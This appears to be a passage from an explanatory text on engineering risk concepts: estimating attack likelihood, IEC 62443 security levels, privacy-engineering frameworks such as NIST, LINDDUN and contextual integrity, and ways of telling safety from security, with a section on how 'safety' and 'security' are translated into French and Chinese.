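Ladkin's main argument is that engineers have no engineering basis for estimating how often intruders will attack. While nobody knows how to exploit a vulnerability, it causes harm only as often as the system reaches the dangerous state by accident. Once somebody has an exploit, a working method of attack, the chance of harm depends on whether a person with the necessary skill and access wants to use it, which can change overnight without any change to the system. Ladkin asks how an engineer could estimate the probability that an attacker has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to damage something.

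Ladkin proposes to replace probability with a measure of what is possible. Engineers would combine the severity of the hazard with one of five levels:

| Level | Situation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody knows of the vulnerability |
| 2 | Somebody knows of it, but no exploit exists |
| 3 | An exploit exists |
| 4 | There is also a way to get the exploit into this particular system |
| 5 | The exploit is in the system and only has to run |

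Some attacks misuse a system's normal services without modifying it, for example by flooding it with requests. These attacks install nothing, so level 3 is the highest level for them. For other attacks, isolating a system from all outside input can keep it at level 3, and repairing the vulnerability removes the problem altogether. Ladkin also records whether a person must trigger the attack or it can run automatically. He considers automatic attacks the greater threat.

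Defenders often cannot tell which level they are at. If a foreign intelligence service has found a vulnerability and kept it secret, the hospital that owns the pump will believe it is still at level 1. Ladkin suggests that methods for estimating the number of undiscovered bugs in a program might also work for undiscovered vulnerabilities. Such estimates would make some statistical analysis possible again, though they would describe the software rather than the attacker's motives.

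ISO/IEC include likelihood in their account of security risk, but define it as the "chance of something happening", which does not have to be a measured frequency. Ross and colleagues also note that people often include likelihood when they express risk.

The practical argument for judging likelihood is that money is limited. Suppose a hospital can afford either to update its pumps or to replace the lock on its server room. There is a known attack against each, and either attack could kill a patient. Ladkin's method might rate the two attacks equally. To choose between the fixes, the hospital has to judge which attack is more likely, even if it doesn't put a number on the likelihood.

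Some crimes are also common enough to have a measurable rate. According to Anderson, banks dismiss about 1% of their branch staff each year, mostly for petty dishonesty. A bank can use a figure like that to plan for next year's thefts. But it has no comparable record of attempts by a foreign state to break into its payment system, and the first such attempt could cost far more than all the petty thefts together.

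Ladkin's objection is strongest against treating the probability of an attack as a property of the equipment, like the rate at which valves stick, and weaker against a manager using a rough judgement about attackers to decide what to fix first. A number in a risk assessment may be presented as a property of the equipment or as a rough judgement, so readers need to know where it came from.

### Grading security by the attacker

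IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, defines security levels without using failure rates. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* lists levels 0 to 4. Level 0 means no particular protection, and each higher level describes the violation that the system should withstand. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* gives a similar scale and lists typical attackers for each level.

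| Security level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | Unintentional | One individual | No attack skills | None, a mistake | Careless employee |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low | Lone hacker |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate | Activist or terrorist group |
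| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High | Nation state |

The lowest level with any requirements covers mistakes, so this security standard also begins with accidents. The IEC links each level to a set of countermeasures.

Security levels and the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 both run from 1 to 4, but the numbers are not comparable. Each safety integrity level is ten times stricter than the one below. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* calls the definitions of the security levels qualitative. Nobody can say that security level 4 is ten times as secure as level 3, or calculate a security level from a safety integrity level. The difference is smaller for software, because its safety integrity levels are not based on measured failure rates either.

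Security can also get worse without any change to the equipment. If someone turns a sophisticated attack into a free program, a lone hacker with generic skills can use it, and a control network that used to withstand such hackers may no longer do so. By contrast, publishing a description of a valve does not make it stick more often.

Engineers normally set security levels separately for each part of a plant. Under Singapore Standards' *SS IEC 62443-3-2* (2026), the national version of one part of the series, they divide the control system into zones and the conduits that connect them, assess the risk to each, and then set its target level. The tank's safety controller might be in one zone and the office computers in another. According to PLCnext's *Security levels*, engineers must then choose components that suit the zone's level.

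Another part of the series, IEC 62443-4-2, covers components. In July 2026, DIN, the German standards body, began a project to amend it to match the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

Setting a target level involves a judgement about likelihood, even though the levels contain no probabilities. An attack by a foreign state would harm almost any plant, but few owners will pay for level 4 everywhere. An owner who chooses level 2 for the office computers has decided that a sophisticated attack on them is too unlikely, or would do too little damage, to justify the cost of protection.

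## How do engineers define privacy, and how does it differ from confidentiality?

The office computers at a chemical plant probably hold personnel files. Good security keeps intruders out of those files, but it does not limit what the company itself does with them. If the company uses sick-leave records to decide whom to dismiss, its staff may feel that it has invaded their privacy, even though no outsider has seen the files. Only some definitions of privacy cover this case.

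### Privacy as a part of security

Firesmith (2003), in *Common Concepts Underlying Safety, Security, and Survivability Engineering*, defined privacy as the degree to which a system prevents unauthorised parties from obtaining sensitive information. In this scheme, privacy consists of confidentiality, which concerns the disclosure of that information, and anonymity, which concerns the unauthorised storage or disclosure of users' identities. Firesmith wanted a list of software qualities that did not overlap, so accidental harm went under safety and malicious harm under security. Privacy became a part of security, alongside others such as access control and integrity.

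These definitions make privacy and confidentiality almost the same thing, which has some odd results. Sensitive information need not describe a person, so a thief who copies a drug formula violates the manufacturer's privacy. If a clerk emails a patient's records to the wrong address, privacy has failed because an unauthorised person now has sensitive information. Firesmith treats privacy as part of security but limits security to malicious harm, and the clerk meant no harm. The mistake doesn't fit well under safety either, because safety in this scheme covers harm to health, property and the environment, and the email may cause none.

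The word "unauthorised" in Firesmith's definition causes a bigger problem. *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (Brooks, Garcia and colleagues, 2017), a NIST report also known as NISTIR 8062, discusses smart electricity meters. A meter read once a month produces 12 readings a year, while one that records every 15 minutes produces 35,040, which can show when the residents are out and which appliances they use. Some communities opposed smart meters mainly because of what the readings could reveal about life at home, and less because they doubted that the utility could keep the data secure. Under Firesmith's definition, the residents' privacy is intact, because the utility has permission to collect the readings and no outsider has obtained them.

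Someone could defend the definition by arguing that the permission was invalid, perhaps because the residents never had a real choice, and so the utility was an unauthorised party. Engineers would then need a way to tell valid permissions from invalid ones, which the definition of confidentiality doesn't provide.

### Harm from authorised processing

Brooks and colleagues draw information security and privacy as two overlapping circles. The overlap contains unauthorised access to personal information, such as an intruder reading the infusion pump's dosing records. The theft of a trade secret is a security problem outside the overlap. The rest of the privacy circle covers harm that arises as a by-product when a system processes personal information as the system's owner planned. "Personal information" here includes any record that someone can link to a particular person, such as a list of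 purchases. NIST (2017) therefore described cybersecurity and privacy as different attributes of a trustworthy system.

Authorised processing of personal data can cause serious harm, even when nobody breaks into a system. People who apply for public benefits may have to answer questions that stigmatise them, and a wrong entry in a government database can make it hard to board an aeroplane. Brooks and colleagues also cite the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which assessed the privacy risks of a genetic research programme. The risks it listed included participants misunderstanding how much sharing they had agreed to, discrimination by employers or insurers, and police access for reasons other than research.

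Security guidance does not help much with such cases. It does not cover whether a consent form is adequate or what information to collect, and it allows authorised staff to use old data for a new purpose. So a hospital could pass a thorough security audit and still have most of its privacy problems.

The report defines privacy engineering as the pursuit of "freedom from conditions that can create problems for individuals with unacceptable consequences", where the problems arise from processing personal information. The wording closely follows NIST's definition of security, but replaces the loss of assets with problems for individuals. The definition also allows for some remaining risk, because every system that processes personal information carries some.

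Brooks and colleagues ask analysts to look for a "problematic data action", anything the system does with personal information that causes a problem for the people concerned. They avoid the word "threat" because the harm can come from the system's normal operation. An analyst looking for threats to a smart meter would be unlikely to list the meter's own readings. Privacy risk depends on how likely a data action is to become problematic and how large the effect would be.

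They estimate that likelihood for a "representative or typical" individual. This can miss people in unusual danger. Most customers might not care if a delivery company showed their address to its drivers, but someone hiding from a violent former partner would care a great deal.

### Objectives for a system

Security engineers can check a design against the objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Brooks and colleagues propose three more for privacy: predictability, manageability and disassociability.

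Predictability means that people can make reliable assumptions about what a system does with personal information. Patients do not need to know how the pump's database works, but they should not be surprised to learn who receives their dosing records. An assessor applying this objective finds out whether patients read and understood the hospital's privacy notice, whereas a compliance assessment would check only that the hospital issued one.

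Manageability means that staff can administer personal information in fine detail, for example by correcting one entry, deleting another and disclosing only part of a third. It does not give patients a right to edit their own records. Such a right would defeat the purpose of a fraud detection system, but an official with suitable privileges should still be able to correct a mistake in one.

Disassociability means that a system processes information without linking it to particular people or devices, except where its operation requires the link. A nurse's screen has to show which patient is receiving which drug, but a technician studying how often the pump's alarms sound needs only the times and alarm codes, not the patients' names. Including the names in the technician's log would violate disassociability but not confidentiality, because the technician has permission to read the log.

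Removing the names from the log might be expensive for the hospital, but Brooks and colleagues do not accept this as a reason to call the names an operational requirement. The hospital may keep them, but it should recognise that it is accepting a risk. In other cases cryptography can remove the link. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, lets people prove who they are without revealing the secret information behind the proof. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what published statistics can reveal about any one person, serves a similar purpose.

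A system can meet all three objectives and still treat people badly. Suppose a hospital sells its dosing records to advertisers. The sales are predictable if patients know about them, and the records are manageable if staff can correct and delete them individually. The hospital could also argue that including patients' names is an operational requirement, because the advertisers want them. The objectives help engineers carry out a privacy policy, but someone still has to decide whether the policy is acceptable.

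European specialists use a similar set of protection goals. *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (Marit Hansen, Meiko Jensen and Martin Rost, 2015) adds unlinkability, transparency and intervenability to the three security objectives. Unlinkability means that nobody can connect personal data across purposes or settings, such as a patient's dosing records and their personnel file. Transparency means that people can understand and reconstruct how an organisation processes the data, and on what legal basis. Intervenability means that people can correct, stop or undo the processing.

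Unlinkability resembles disassociability, and transparency resembles predictability. Intervenability is less like manageability, because it is meant mainly for the people the data describe, while the NIST report leaves it to policy whether those people get any control. Hansen, Jensen and Rost also note that some of their goals conflict. For example, integrity requires data to stay unchanged, while intervenability requires that someone be able to change them.

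### Principles and threat lists

Many organisations start from a list of principles instead. ISO/IEC 29100, an international framework for privacy, has eleven:

- consent and choice
- legitimate and specified purposes
- limits on collection
- data minimisation
- limits on use, retention and disclosure
- accuracy and quality
- openness, transparency and notice
- individual participation and access
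- accountability
- information security
- compliance with privacy law.

Information security is only one item here, so the framework treats security as a part of privacy, the reverse of Firesmith's arrangement. Security and privacy are better described as overlapping, because neither arrangement fits every case. The stolen drug formula is a security problem even though it involves no personal information, and the smart meter raises a privacy problem without any breach.

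The US government published an early set of such principles in 1973. Brooks and colleagues quote Stuart Shapiro of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, who criticised later sets for letting an organisation collect personal information for almost any purpose, and for encouraging assessors to look for broken principles instead of effects on people. ISO/IEC 29100 partly addresses the first objection by requiring a legitimate purpose. It also calls for privacy risk assessment but, as Brooks and colleagues note, does not explain how to do one.

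LINDDUN, a method developed at the University of Leuven in Belgium, is more practical. Analysts diagram how data move between people, programs and storage, then ask which of seven kinds of threat could occur at each part of the diagram. The method's name is made up of the initials of the seven threats. It is modelled on STRIDE, a security method that two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. STRIDE stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have).

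| LINDDUN category | Example on the infusion pump | Counterpart in STRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | An analyst sees that two unnamed records belong to the same patient | None |
| Identifying | The analyst works out who that patient is from the drug, ward and date | None |
| Non-repudiation | A patient cannot plausibly deny having received treatment for addiction | Repudiation, which is the opposite |
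| Detecting | An outsider learns that a patient has a record at an addiction clinic, without reading it | None |
| Disclosure of data | An outsider reads the record | Information disclosure |
| Unawareness | The patient does not know that the manufacturer receives the records | None |
| Non-compliance | The hospital keeps the records for longer than the law allows | None |

Disclosure, which corresponds to confidentiality, is the only category that appears in both lists with the same meaning. An analyst who used only STRIDE could easily miss that the patient does not know where the records go.

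Non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did what, is the opposite of repudiation, the ability to deny it. Security engineers want non-repudiation, and Firesmith lists it as a part of security, alongside privacy. For privacy engineers, the same proof can be a threat. The two aims are compatible if they apply to different people. For example, a hospital can keep proof of which nurse changed a dose without keeping proof that a named patient attended an addiction clinic.

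In LINDDUN, the word "threat" also covers things that the system's owner does, such as keeping records for too long. Brooks and colleagues thought such an extension was possible but would cause confusion. One advantage is that a team already trained in STRIDE can use the same diagrams.

### Contextual integrity

An analyst can use any of these lists to find out that the manufacturer receives the patient's dosing records, but needs another method to decide whether it should. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed one in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, rather than secrecy or control over information. Every social setting, such as medicine, work or friendship, has norms about who may tell what to whom, and a flow that breaks the norms of its setting violates privacy.

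To describe a flow, one has to state five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, for example in confidence, with consent, by legal order or in exchange for money. Here is the same medical fact in two flows:

| Parameter | Proper flow | Improper flow |
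|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ward nurse | Ward nurse |
| Recipient | The patient's cancer specialist | The patient's employer |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | Name and dose of a cancer drug | Name and dose of a cancer drug |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | As a favour to the employer |

In a hospital, a nurse is expected to tell the specialist which drug a patient is taking, and it could be wrong not to. The norms between employer and employee are different. An employer may normally know that an employee is ill and for how long, but not which drug the employee is taking.

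A flow can also become improper when only one parameter changes. Suppose a hospital sends dosing records to an insurer so that the insurer can pay for the treatment. Most patients expect this. Now suppose the hospital sells the same records to the same insurer, which uses them to price life insurance. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information are unchanged, and only the transmission principle differs. A typical access rule that lets the insurer read the dosing records permits both flows. To distinguish them, engineers would have to include the purpose in the rule and check how the insurer used the records, which is difficult once the records have left the hospital.

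New technology often creates flows of information that have no settled norms. Nissenbaum compares a new flow with existing practice and presumes that any departure is a violation. The new flow may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. For example, a wireless pump that sends dosing records to its manufacturer adds a recipient that older pumps did not have. This is much easier to justify if the manufacturer uses the records to find software defects, which serves medicine's purpose of treating patients safely, than if it uses them to advertise drugs.

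Critics object that people disagree about norms, and that existing practice may be unfair. A patient, a hospital manager and an insurer could each give a different account of what is normal. Somebody therefore has to settle the norms before an engineer can build contextual integrity into a system, as with any other security or privacy policy. The five parameters at least make clear what has to be settled.

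### Solove's taxonomy

Daniel Solove, a law professor, doubted that one definition could cover everything people call privacy. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), he sorted sixteen activities that cause privacy problems into four groups.

| Group | Activities |
|---|---|
| Collecting information | Surveillance, interrogation |
| Processing information | Aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use, exclusion |
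| Spreading information | Breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation, distortion |
| Invading people's affairs | Intrusion, decisional interference |

Aggregation is combining pieces of information that reveal little separately. Secondary use is using information for a new purpose without consent. Exclusion is failing to let people know about their records or take part in decisions about those records. Decisional interference is government intrusion into people's decisions about their private affairs. Breach of confidentiality is breaking a promise to keep a person's information confidential, which is narrower than the term's meaning in engineering.

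In Solove's taxonomy, the sale of dosing records to the life insurer is a secondary use, and probably also a breach of confidentiality. Contextual integrity better explains why the sale is wrong when the payment claim was not. The taxonomy identifies the kind of problem, but people still have to weigh that problem against the benefits of the activity.

The taxonomy has a wider scope, however. A salesperson who keeps telephoning a patient at home intrudes on the patient's privacy even if no personal information passes between them, and Nissenbaum's five parameters barely apply to that case. Brooks and colleagues, who based their own illustrative list of privacy problems on Solove's work, similarly suggest that a definition of privacy built on personal information may be too narrow for machines that act on the physical world. Police who stopped a self-driving car remotely, for example, would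 limit the passengers' freedom as well as process information about them.

### The NIST Privacy Framework

NIST turned many of these ideas into its Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations first published in January 2020. *A view from DC*, a column from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes it as one of the most influential documents in the profession. The framework divides privacy work into five functions: Identify, Govern, Control, Communicate and Protect. Protect covers breaches and other security events, while the other four mainly deal with risks from the organisation's own data processing.

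NIST issued a draft of version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework in April 2025 and took comments until 13 June (NIST, 2025). The main aim was to match the framework to version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many of the same organisations use. According to JD Supra's *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI* (2025), the draft also covers AI risks, including bias in AI-assisted decisions and deepfakes that infringe a person's rights over their own likeness. Both can occur without anyone obtaining a confidential record.

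The final version was due by the end of 2025, but NIST missed that date. Early the following year, NIST (2026) announced that it had reviewed every comment and that the final version was "coming soon", but in April its publications site still listed only the draft. NIST also planned a guide for small businesses and a worked example of how a hypothetical organisation could use the new version.

### Who is harmed, and how badly

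A privacy failure often harms somebody who neither uses nor owns the system. The nurse operates the pump and the hospital owns it, but the dosing records describe the patient. Safety engineers also protect such people, including pedestrians whom a car might hit, but a car can only hit people near it, whereas a privacy failure can harm people who have never been near the system. When veterans give DNA to a research programme, they also reveal something about their siblings and children, who may never have heard of the programme and cannot refuse consent.

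People usually know when they have been physically injured, and a hospital can record the injury. But a patient who pays more for life insurance may never learn that a dosing record was the reason. If nobody reports such cases, engineers cannot calculate a failure rate.

The severity of the harm is also difficult to measure. Suppose a hospital shares the records of 100,000 patients, and as a result one patient in 1,000 pays $500 a year more for insurance. The expected loss is easy to calculate:

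100,000 × 0.001 × $500 = $50,000 a year

This figure leaves out the embarrassment of a patient whose colleagues learn about an illness, because there is no agreed scale for it. It also leaves out patients who stop coming to the hospital because they fear exposure. The Department of Veterans Affairs included such changes in behaviour in its assessment, and recognised that people may make them because they believe they have lost their privacy, whether or not they have.

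An organisation can instead count its own losses, such as fines, legal fees and lost customers. These are easier to measure, but they may not reflect the harm to the patients. If no patient finds out about the sharing, the hospital may lose nothing, while the 100 patients who pay more for insurance still lose $50,000 a year.

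## Where does safety end and security begin?

When a hospital shares patients' records with an insurer, nobody has attacked the hospital and none of its equipment has failed, so engineers can treat this as a privacy case. Safety and security are harder to tell apart, because an accident and an attack can cause the same injury through the same weakness. Engineers have distinguished them in at least four ways, by asking whether anyone meant harm, whether the system causes the harm or suffers it, how a failure leads to harm, and what kind of thing the harm affects.

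In ordinary cases the answers agree. A worn valve that scalds a worker is a safety problem on all four lines, and a thief who copies a company's secret formula is a security problem on all four. These cases are more difficult:

- A saboteur reprograms the controller of a factory robot, which then injures workers.
- An employee makes a backup of customer records public by mistake.
- Attackers flood an ambulance dispatch line with calls, so patients cannot get through.
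- Lightning strikes a data centre and destroys some of its servers.
- An operator at a chemical plant disables an alarm to save time, and a leak later injures people nearby.

### Whether anyone meant harm

The best-known way to distinguish safety from security is by intent. Firesmith defined safety as the degree to which a system prevents, detects and reacts to accidental harm, and security as the same for malicious harm. Lin and colleagues describe much the same distinction as established in engineering. Because Firesmith's definition includes detection and reaction, an alarm that reports a gas leak adds to safety even though it doesn't stop the leak.

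Engineers need different tests and calculations for an attacker than for noise and wear, but people don't always know which they face. Suppose hundreds of calls a minute reach the ambulance dispatch line. The cause might be an attacker's computer or a train crash with many witnesses, and the dispatchers have to restore the service before anyone finds out which. Firesmith had a third term for such cases, survivability, which covers both accidental and malicious harm to essential services. Firesmith also recommended grouping safety, security and survivability under a new quality called defensibility, with "incident" covering both accidents and attacks, and "danger" covering both hazards and threats. Firesmith thought the similarities between the disciplines greatly outweighed the differences.

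Some definitions that separate safety from security by intent also leave some failures in neither category. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022), a set of recommendations for the Cyber Resilience Act, defines security as freedom from adversarial failures. It adds that obtaining personal or other information involves no direct safety element, whether or not an adversary was responsible. Under these definitions, if an employee makes a backup of customer data public by mistake, that is neither a security failure nor directly a safety failure, although the customers may suffer a good deal.

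### Whether the system causes the harm or suffers it

Safety and security can also be distinguished by the direction of harm: safety means that the system does not harm its environment, and security means that the environment does not harm the system. Zhao (2026) takes this distinction from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical systems, in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this safety is not that safety"), a paper on Chinese terminology. Slides for the University of Washington's *Critical Systems Design* make a similar distinction, associating safety with behaviour that directly or indirectly threatens human life, and security with a system's ability to protect itself.

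The direction line helps describe a chain of events. In the sabotage case, the environment harms the system when the saboteur reprograms the controller, and the system then harms its environment when the robot hits a worker. An engineer can ask separately how to keep saboteurs out of the controller and how to stop a reprogrammed robot from reaching anyone.

Lightning is harder to classify by the direction of harm. It comes from the environment and damages the data centre, so read literally, the direction line makes it a security problem, even though locks and passwords can't prevent it. Zhao calls the direction line incomplete, and elsewhere in the paper lists environmental disturbances among the sources of safety risk. That makes lightning a safety problem, but only because there is no attacker, so the classification again depends on intent.

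The answer also depends on where the system boundary is drawn, even when the operator's action is the same. If the chemical plant's operator is part of the system, as in an STPA diagram, then by disabling the alarm the system acts on itself before it harms the people nearby. Avižienis and colleagues instead place operators in the environment of the computer system they use. On that view, an operator who disables the alarm is part of the environment damaging the system, which would make this first step a security problem.

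### How a failure leads to harm

In *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992), the British computer scientists Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson distinguished safety from security by what a system's failure could do, rather than by what caused the failure. One of their two distinctions concerned causal structure. A system is safety-critical if its failure could harm us immediately and directly, and security-critical if its failure could enable other people to harm us or make it easier for them. A car's brakes are safety-critical in this sense, while the lock on a bank vault is security-critical, because its failure does no harm unless someone steals from the vault.

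The other distinction concerned the degree of harm. Absolute harm, such as a death, belongs to safety, while relative harm, which leaves somebody worse off compared with others, belongs to security. If a company's secret formula leaks, for example, the company still has the formula but loses its advantage over its competitors.

Engineers can draw this line while still designing a system, because they don't need to know who or what will make it fail. The line also works for the backup. Publishing customer records does not directly injure the customers, but it helps fraudsters impersonate them, so the system that stored the backup was critical to security even though the employee meant no harm.

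The ambulance line is harder to classify. If a patient dies of a heart attack because nobody answered, the harm is absolute, which points to safety. But the failed telephone line removed a protection against an existing illness; it didn't cause the heart attack or help anyone else cause it. Many safety systems, including fire alarms and the relief valve on a chemical tank, also protect against dangers they don't cause, so a strict reading of "direct" would exclude much of what safety engineers build. A looser reading would include these systems but make the causal distinction less sharp.

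The two distinctions can also classify the same failure differently. If an infusion pump doesn't check who is sending it commands, that failure leads to an overdose only if an intruder exploits it, so the causal structure is that of security. But the overdose could kill the patient, which is absolute harm and therefore a matter of safety.

### What kind of thing the harm affects

Firesmith also noted that the two disciplines mostly protect different things, "especially people" in safety and "especially sensitive data" in security. *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) describes safety engineering as emphasising accidents that harm people, and security engineering as emphasising attacks that damage assets. It locates the overlap in attacks that injure people, whether intentionally or as a side effect.

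This is a reasonable description of what the two groups spend their time on, but it works less well as a definition. IEC 61508 covers property as well as people, and Winstead and colleagues include physical property among the assets that security protects, so the data centre's servers could belong to either discipline.

### Combining direction and intent

*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) reviews existing definitions of safety and security and provides a grid that shows which meaning a writer intends, without choosing among them. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental. One side of the grid gives the direction of the harm, including harm that a system does to itself, and the other gives the intent. Each of the six cells has its own name. The examples here use the factory robot and the data centre.

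| Direction | Malicious | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Environment harms system | Defence: a saboteur reprograms the controller | Robustness: lightning destroys a server |
| System harms itself | Self-protection: a technician with authorised access wipes the controller's memory | Reliability: a worn part stops the robot |
| System harms environment | Safeguards: the reprogrammed robot hits a worker | Containment ability: a faulty robot hits a worker |

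Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet used this grid to compare definitions from three sectors: the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks. They found inconsistencies and overlaps between the definitions.

The usual vocabulary of these sectors shows how such conflicts arise. Power engineers call a grid secure if it can withstand sudden disturbances, such as a short circuit or the unexpected loss of a generator. This meaning doesn't require an attacker and falls mainly under robustness and reliability. In nuclear power, safety includes withstanding an earthquake or the loss of outside electricity, while security deals with theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. A short circuit on the power line outside a nuclear station can therefore be a security problem for the grid operator and a safety problem for the station's staff.

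In data networks, "security" usually means protection against attackers. If a power company hires a network specialist to improve "grid security", the specialist might begin with a threat model, while the company's engineers expect a study of what happens when a generator fails. They would notice the misunderstanding sooner if the contract said "defence" or "robustness" instead.

SEMA also has limits. The direction of a risk still depends on where the system boundary is drawn, and there are only two categories of intent, malicious and accidental. The operator who disabled the alarm acted on purpose but meant no harm, so that act has to be classed as accidental, along with the lightning.

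### Deliberate acts without malice

The 2004 taxonomy has a finer classification. Avižienis and colleagues describe each fault by eight either-or questions:

- whether it arose during development or use
- whether it is inside or outside the system
- whether it is natural or human-made
- whether it affects hardware or software
- whether it is malicious
- whether it is deliberate
- whether it is accidental or due to incompetence
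- whether it is permanent or temporary.

Eight such questions would allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but many make no sense. For example, questions about intent and competence don't apply to lightning. Avižienis and colleagues identified 31 likely combinations.

Treating malice and deliberateness as separate questions allows for operators who act deliberately but mean no harm. A non-malicious fault may be a mistake, in which people do something without realising it, or a bad decision, in which they do what they intended but choose wrongly. An operator may deliberately break a procedure without seeing what damage could follow. Developers also make bad decisions, often to save money or to make a system faster or easier to use, and may recognise them as faults only after the system has failed.

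Avižienis and colleagues disagree with the usual view that all non-malicious faults are accidents. Some serious faults occur because a person, or a whole organisation, lacks the competence for the job. Their example of organisational incompetence is the failed programme to replace US air traffic control systems, which wasted $1.5 billion. A board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether a fault was due to accident or incompetence.

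This classification also shows why it is hard to sort whole incidents by intent. Suppose a manufacturer leaves a password check out of a pump to save money, and an intruder later uses the gap to change a dose. The missing check is a deliberate but non-malicious development fault, and the intruder's command is a malicious external fault. The incident required both, so it has no single cause to label malicious or non-malicious. If investigators record only the intruder's part, they may miss the decision that made the attack possible.

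### The five cases compared

The table applies each test to the five cases. Under the intent test, any act without malice counts as accidental. The employee and the operator count as parts of their organisations' systems.

| Case | Intent | Direction | Causal structure and degree of harm | Kind of asset | SEMA | 2004 fault class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged controller injures workers | Security | Security, then safety | Safety | Safety | Defence, then safeguards | Malicious |
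| Backup made public by mistake | Safety, if either | Safety | Security | Security | Containment ability | Non-malicious, not deliberate |
| Attack silences ambulance line | Security | Security, then safety | Safety by degree, unclear by structure | Safety | Defence, then safeguards | Malicious |
| Lightning strikes data centre | Safety | Security | Depends on what the servers do | Security | Robustness | Natural |
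| Operator disables alarm | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety | Reliability, then containment ability | Non-malicious, deliberate |

The intent, direction, harm and asset tests give the same answer only for the operator, and even that agreement depends on the table's assumptions. If a deliberate act cannot count as an accident, the intent test places the operator's case under neither safety nor security.

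The intent and asset tests give opposite answers in the other four cases. Two of these are attacks that hurt people, and two are accidents that affect data or equipment. The intent test depends on the cause and the asset test on what is harmed, so they disagree on any case of either kind. Both kinds are becoming more common as more machines that can injure people go online and more organisations keep their valuable assets as data.

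Classifying by direction gives the strangest results. It makes the published backup a safety problem, because the organisation's own system released information that harmed people outside it, and it makes lightning a security problem. Few engineers would use either label without an explanation. The table's entry for lightning under causal structure is also unsatisfying, because it depends on what the servers store. Losing holiday photographs kills nobody, but losing a hospital's drug records might. This dependence is easier to accept, since an engineer deciding how much to spend on lightning protection would need to know what the servers store anyway.

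The 2004 scheme records the fault and the lost attribute separately, so an incident doesn't have to be classified by only its cause or its consequence. The ambulance line lost availability through a malicious fault, and it also lost safety if patients died. The data centre lost availability through a natural fault. Both might need some of the same equipment, such as a spare line or a second site, but the ambulance service's spare line must also withstand an attacker who knows it exists and floods it next.

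This difference in how an attacker responds is a better reason to keep intent in the description than the fact that the intruder is to blame. Some protections work regardless of intent. A mechanical relief valve on a chemical tank opens at its set pressure whether a broken sensor or a remote intruder caused the pressure to rise, so engineers can install it without knowing which to expect. But if the threat model includes a saboteur on the site, who could block the valve, they have to consider intent again.

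### One word or two

Many languages have only one common word for both safety and security. Spiekermann lists *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish, *segurança* in Portuguese and *säkerhet* in Swedish. Speakers can add a qualifier to distinguish them. German engineers write *funktionale Sicherheit* for functional safety and *IT-Sicherheit* for computer security.

French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but French writers disagree about which means safety and which means security. Both come from the Latin *securus*, according to an article from Techniques de l'Ingénieur (2019), a French technical encyclopedia. A glossary from the same encyclopedia uses *sûreté* for protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in *sûreté nucléaire*, which means nuclear safety. INHESJ (2014), a French government institute for security studies, also used *sûreté* for the protection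 of company staff in places where terrorists or criminals might attack them.

Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016), in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*, follow Piètre-Cambacédès in using the words the other way round, with *sûreté* for accidental risks and *sécurité* for malicious ones. But they also write that work on accidental risks aims at the *sécurité* of people and property, the ordinary French phrase. In the English version of Vallée's *Information security and safety for risk management*, "security" covers both random dangers and deliberate threats.

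A French company that asks for an expert in *sûreté* might therefore get either a specialist in failure rates or a former police officer. The nuclear industry is an exception, which makes translation harder still. There, *sûreté* concerns accidents and *sécurité* mainly concerns malicious acts. IRSN, formerly France's institute for nuclear safety and radiation protection, presents them as complementary fields with similar design principles, including several layers of defence, although the state has a different role in each.

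Computer scientists and engineers writing in Chinese have long translated both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*. In May 2026, Zhao of Wuhan University proposed that they keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. *Anbao* already refers to protecting people and institutions, for example in arrangements between Chinese embassies and local police.

The difficulty of translating "safety" and "security" into Chinese is clearest in phrases that need both words, because *anquan* can mean either. "Safety-security co-assurance", which means gathering evidence for both properties together, becomes something like "*anquan-anquan* co-assurance". Adding a qualifier does not always help. "Functional *anquan*" already has a fixed meaning in standards, so it cannot be used for safety in general, and "system *anquan*" could mean either system safety or system security.

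Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers claim to have dealt with every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker might bypass the check on software updates and install an update that changes how the car detects objects. If the review documents call this an *anquan* problem, a reviewer may ask only whether the developers listed enough hazards, and not ask for a threat model or evidence that the update check works. This oversight is plausible, but Zhao does not report a case of it.

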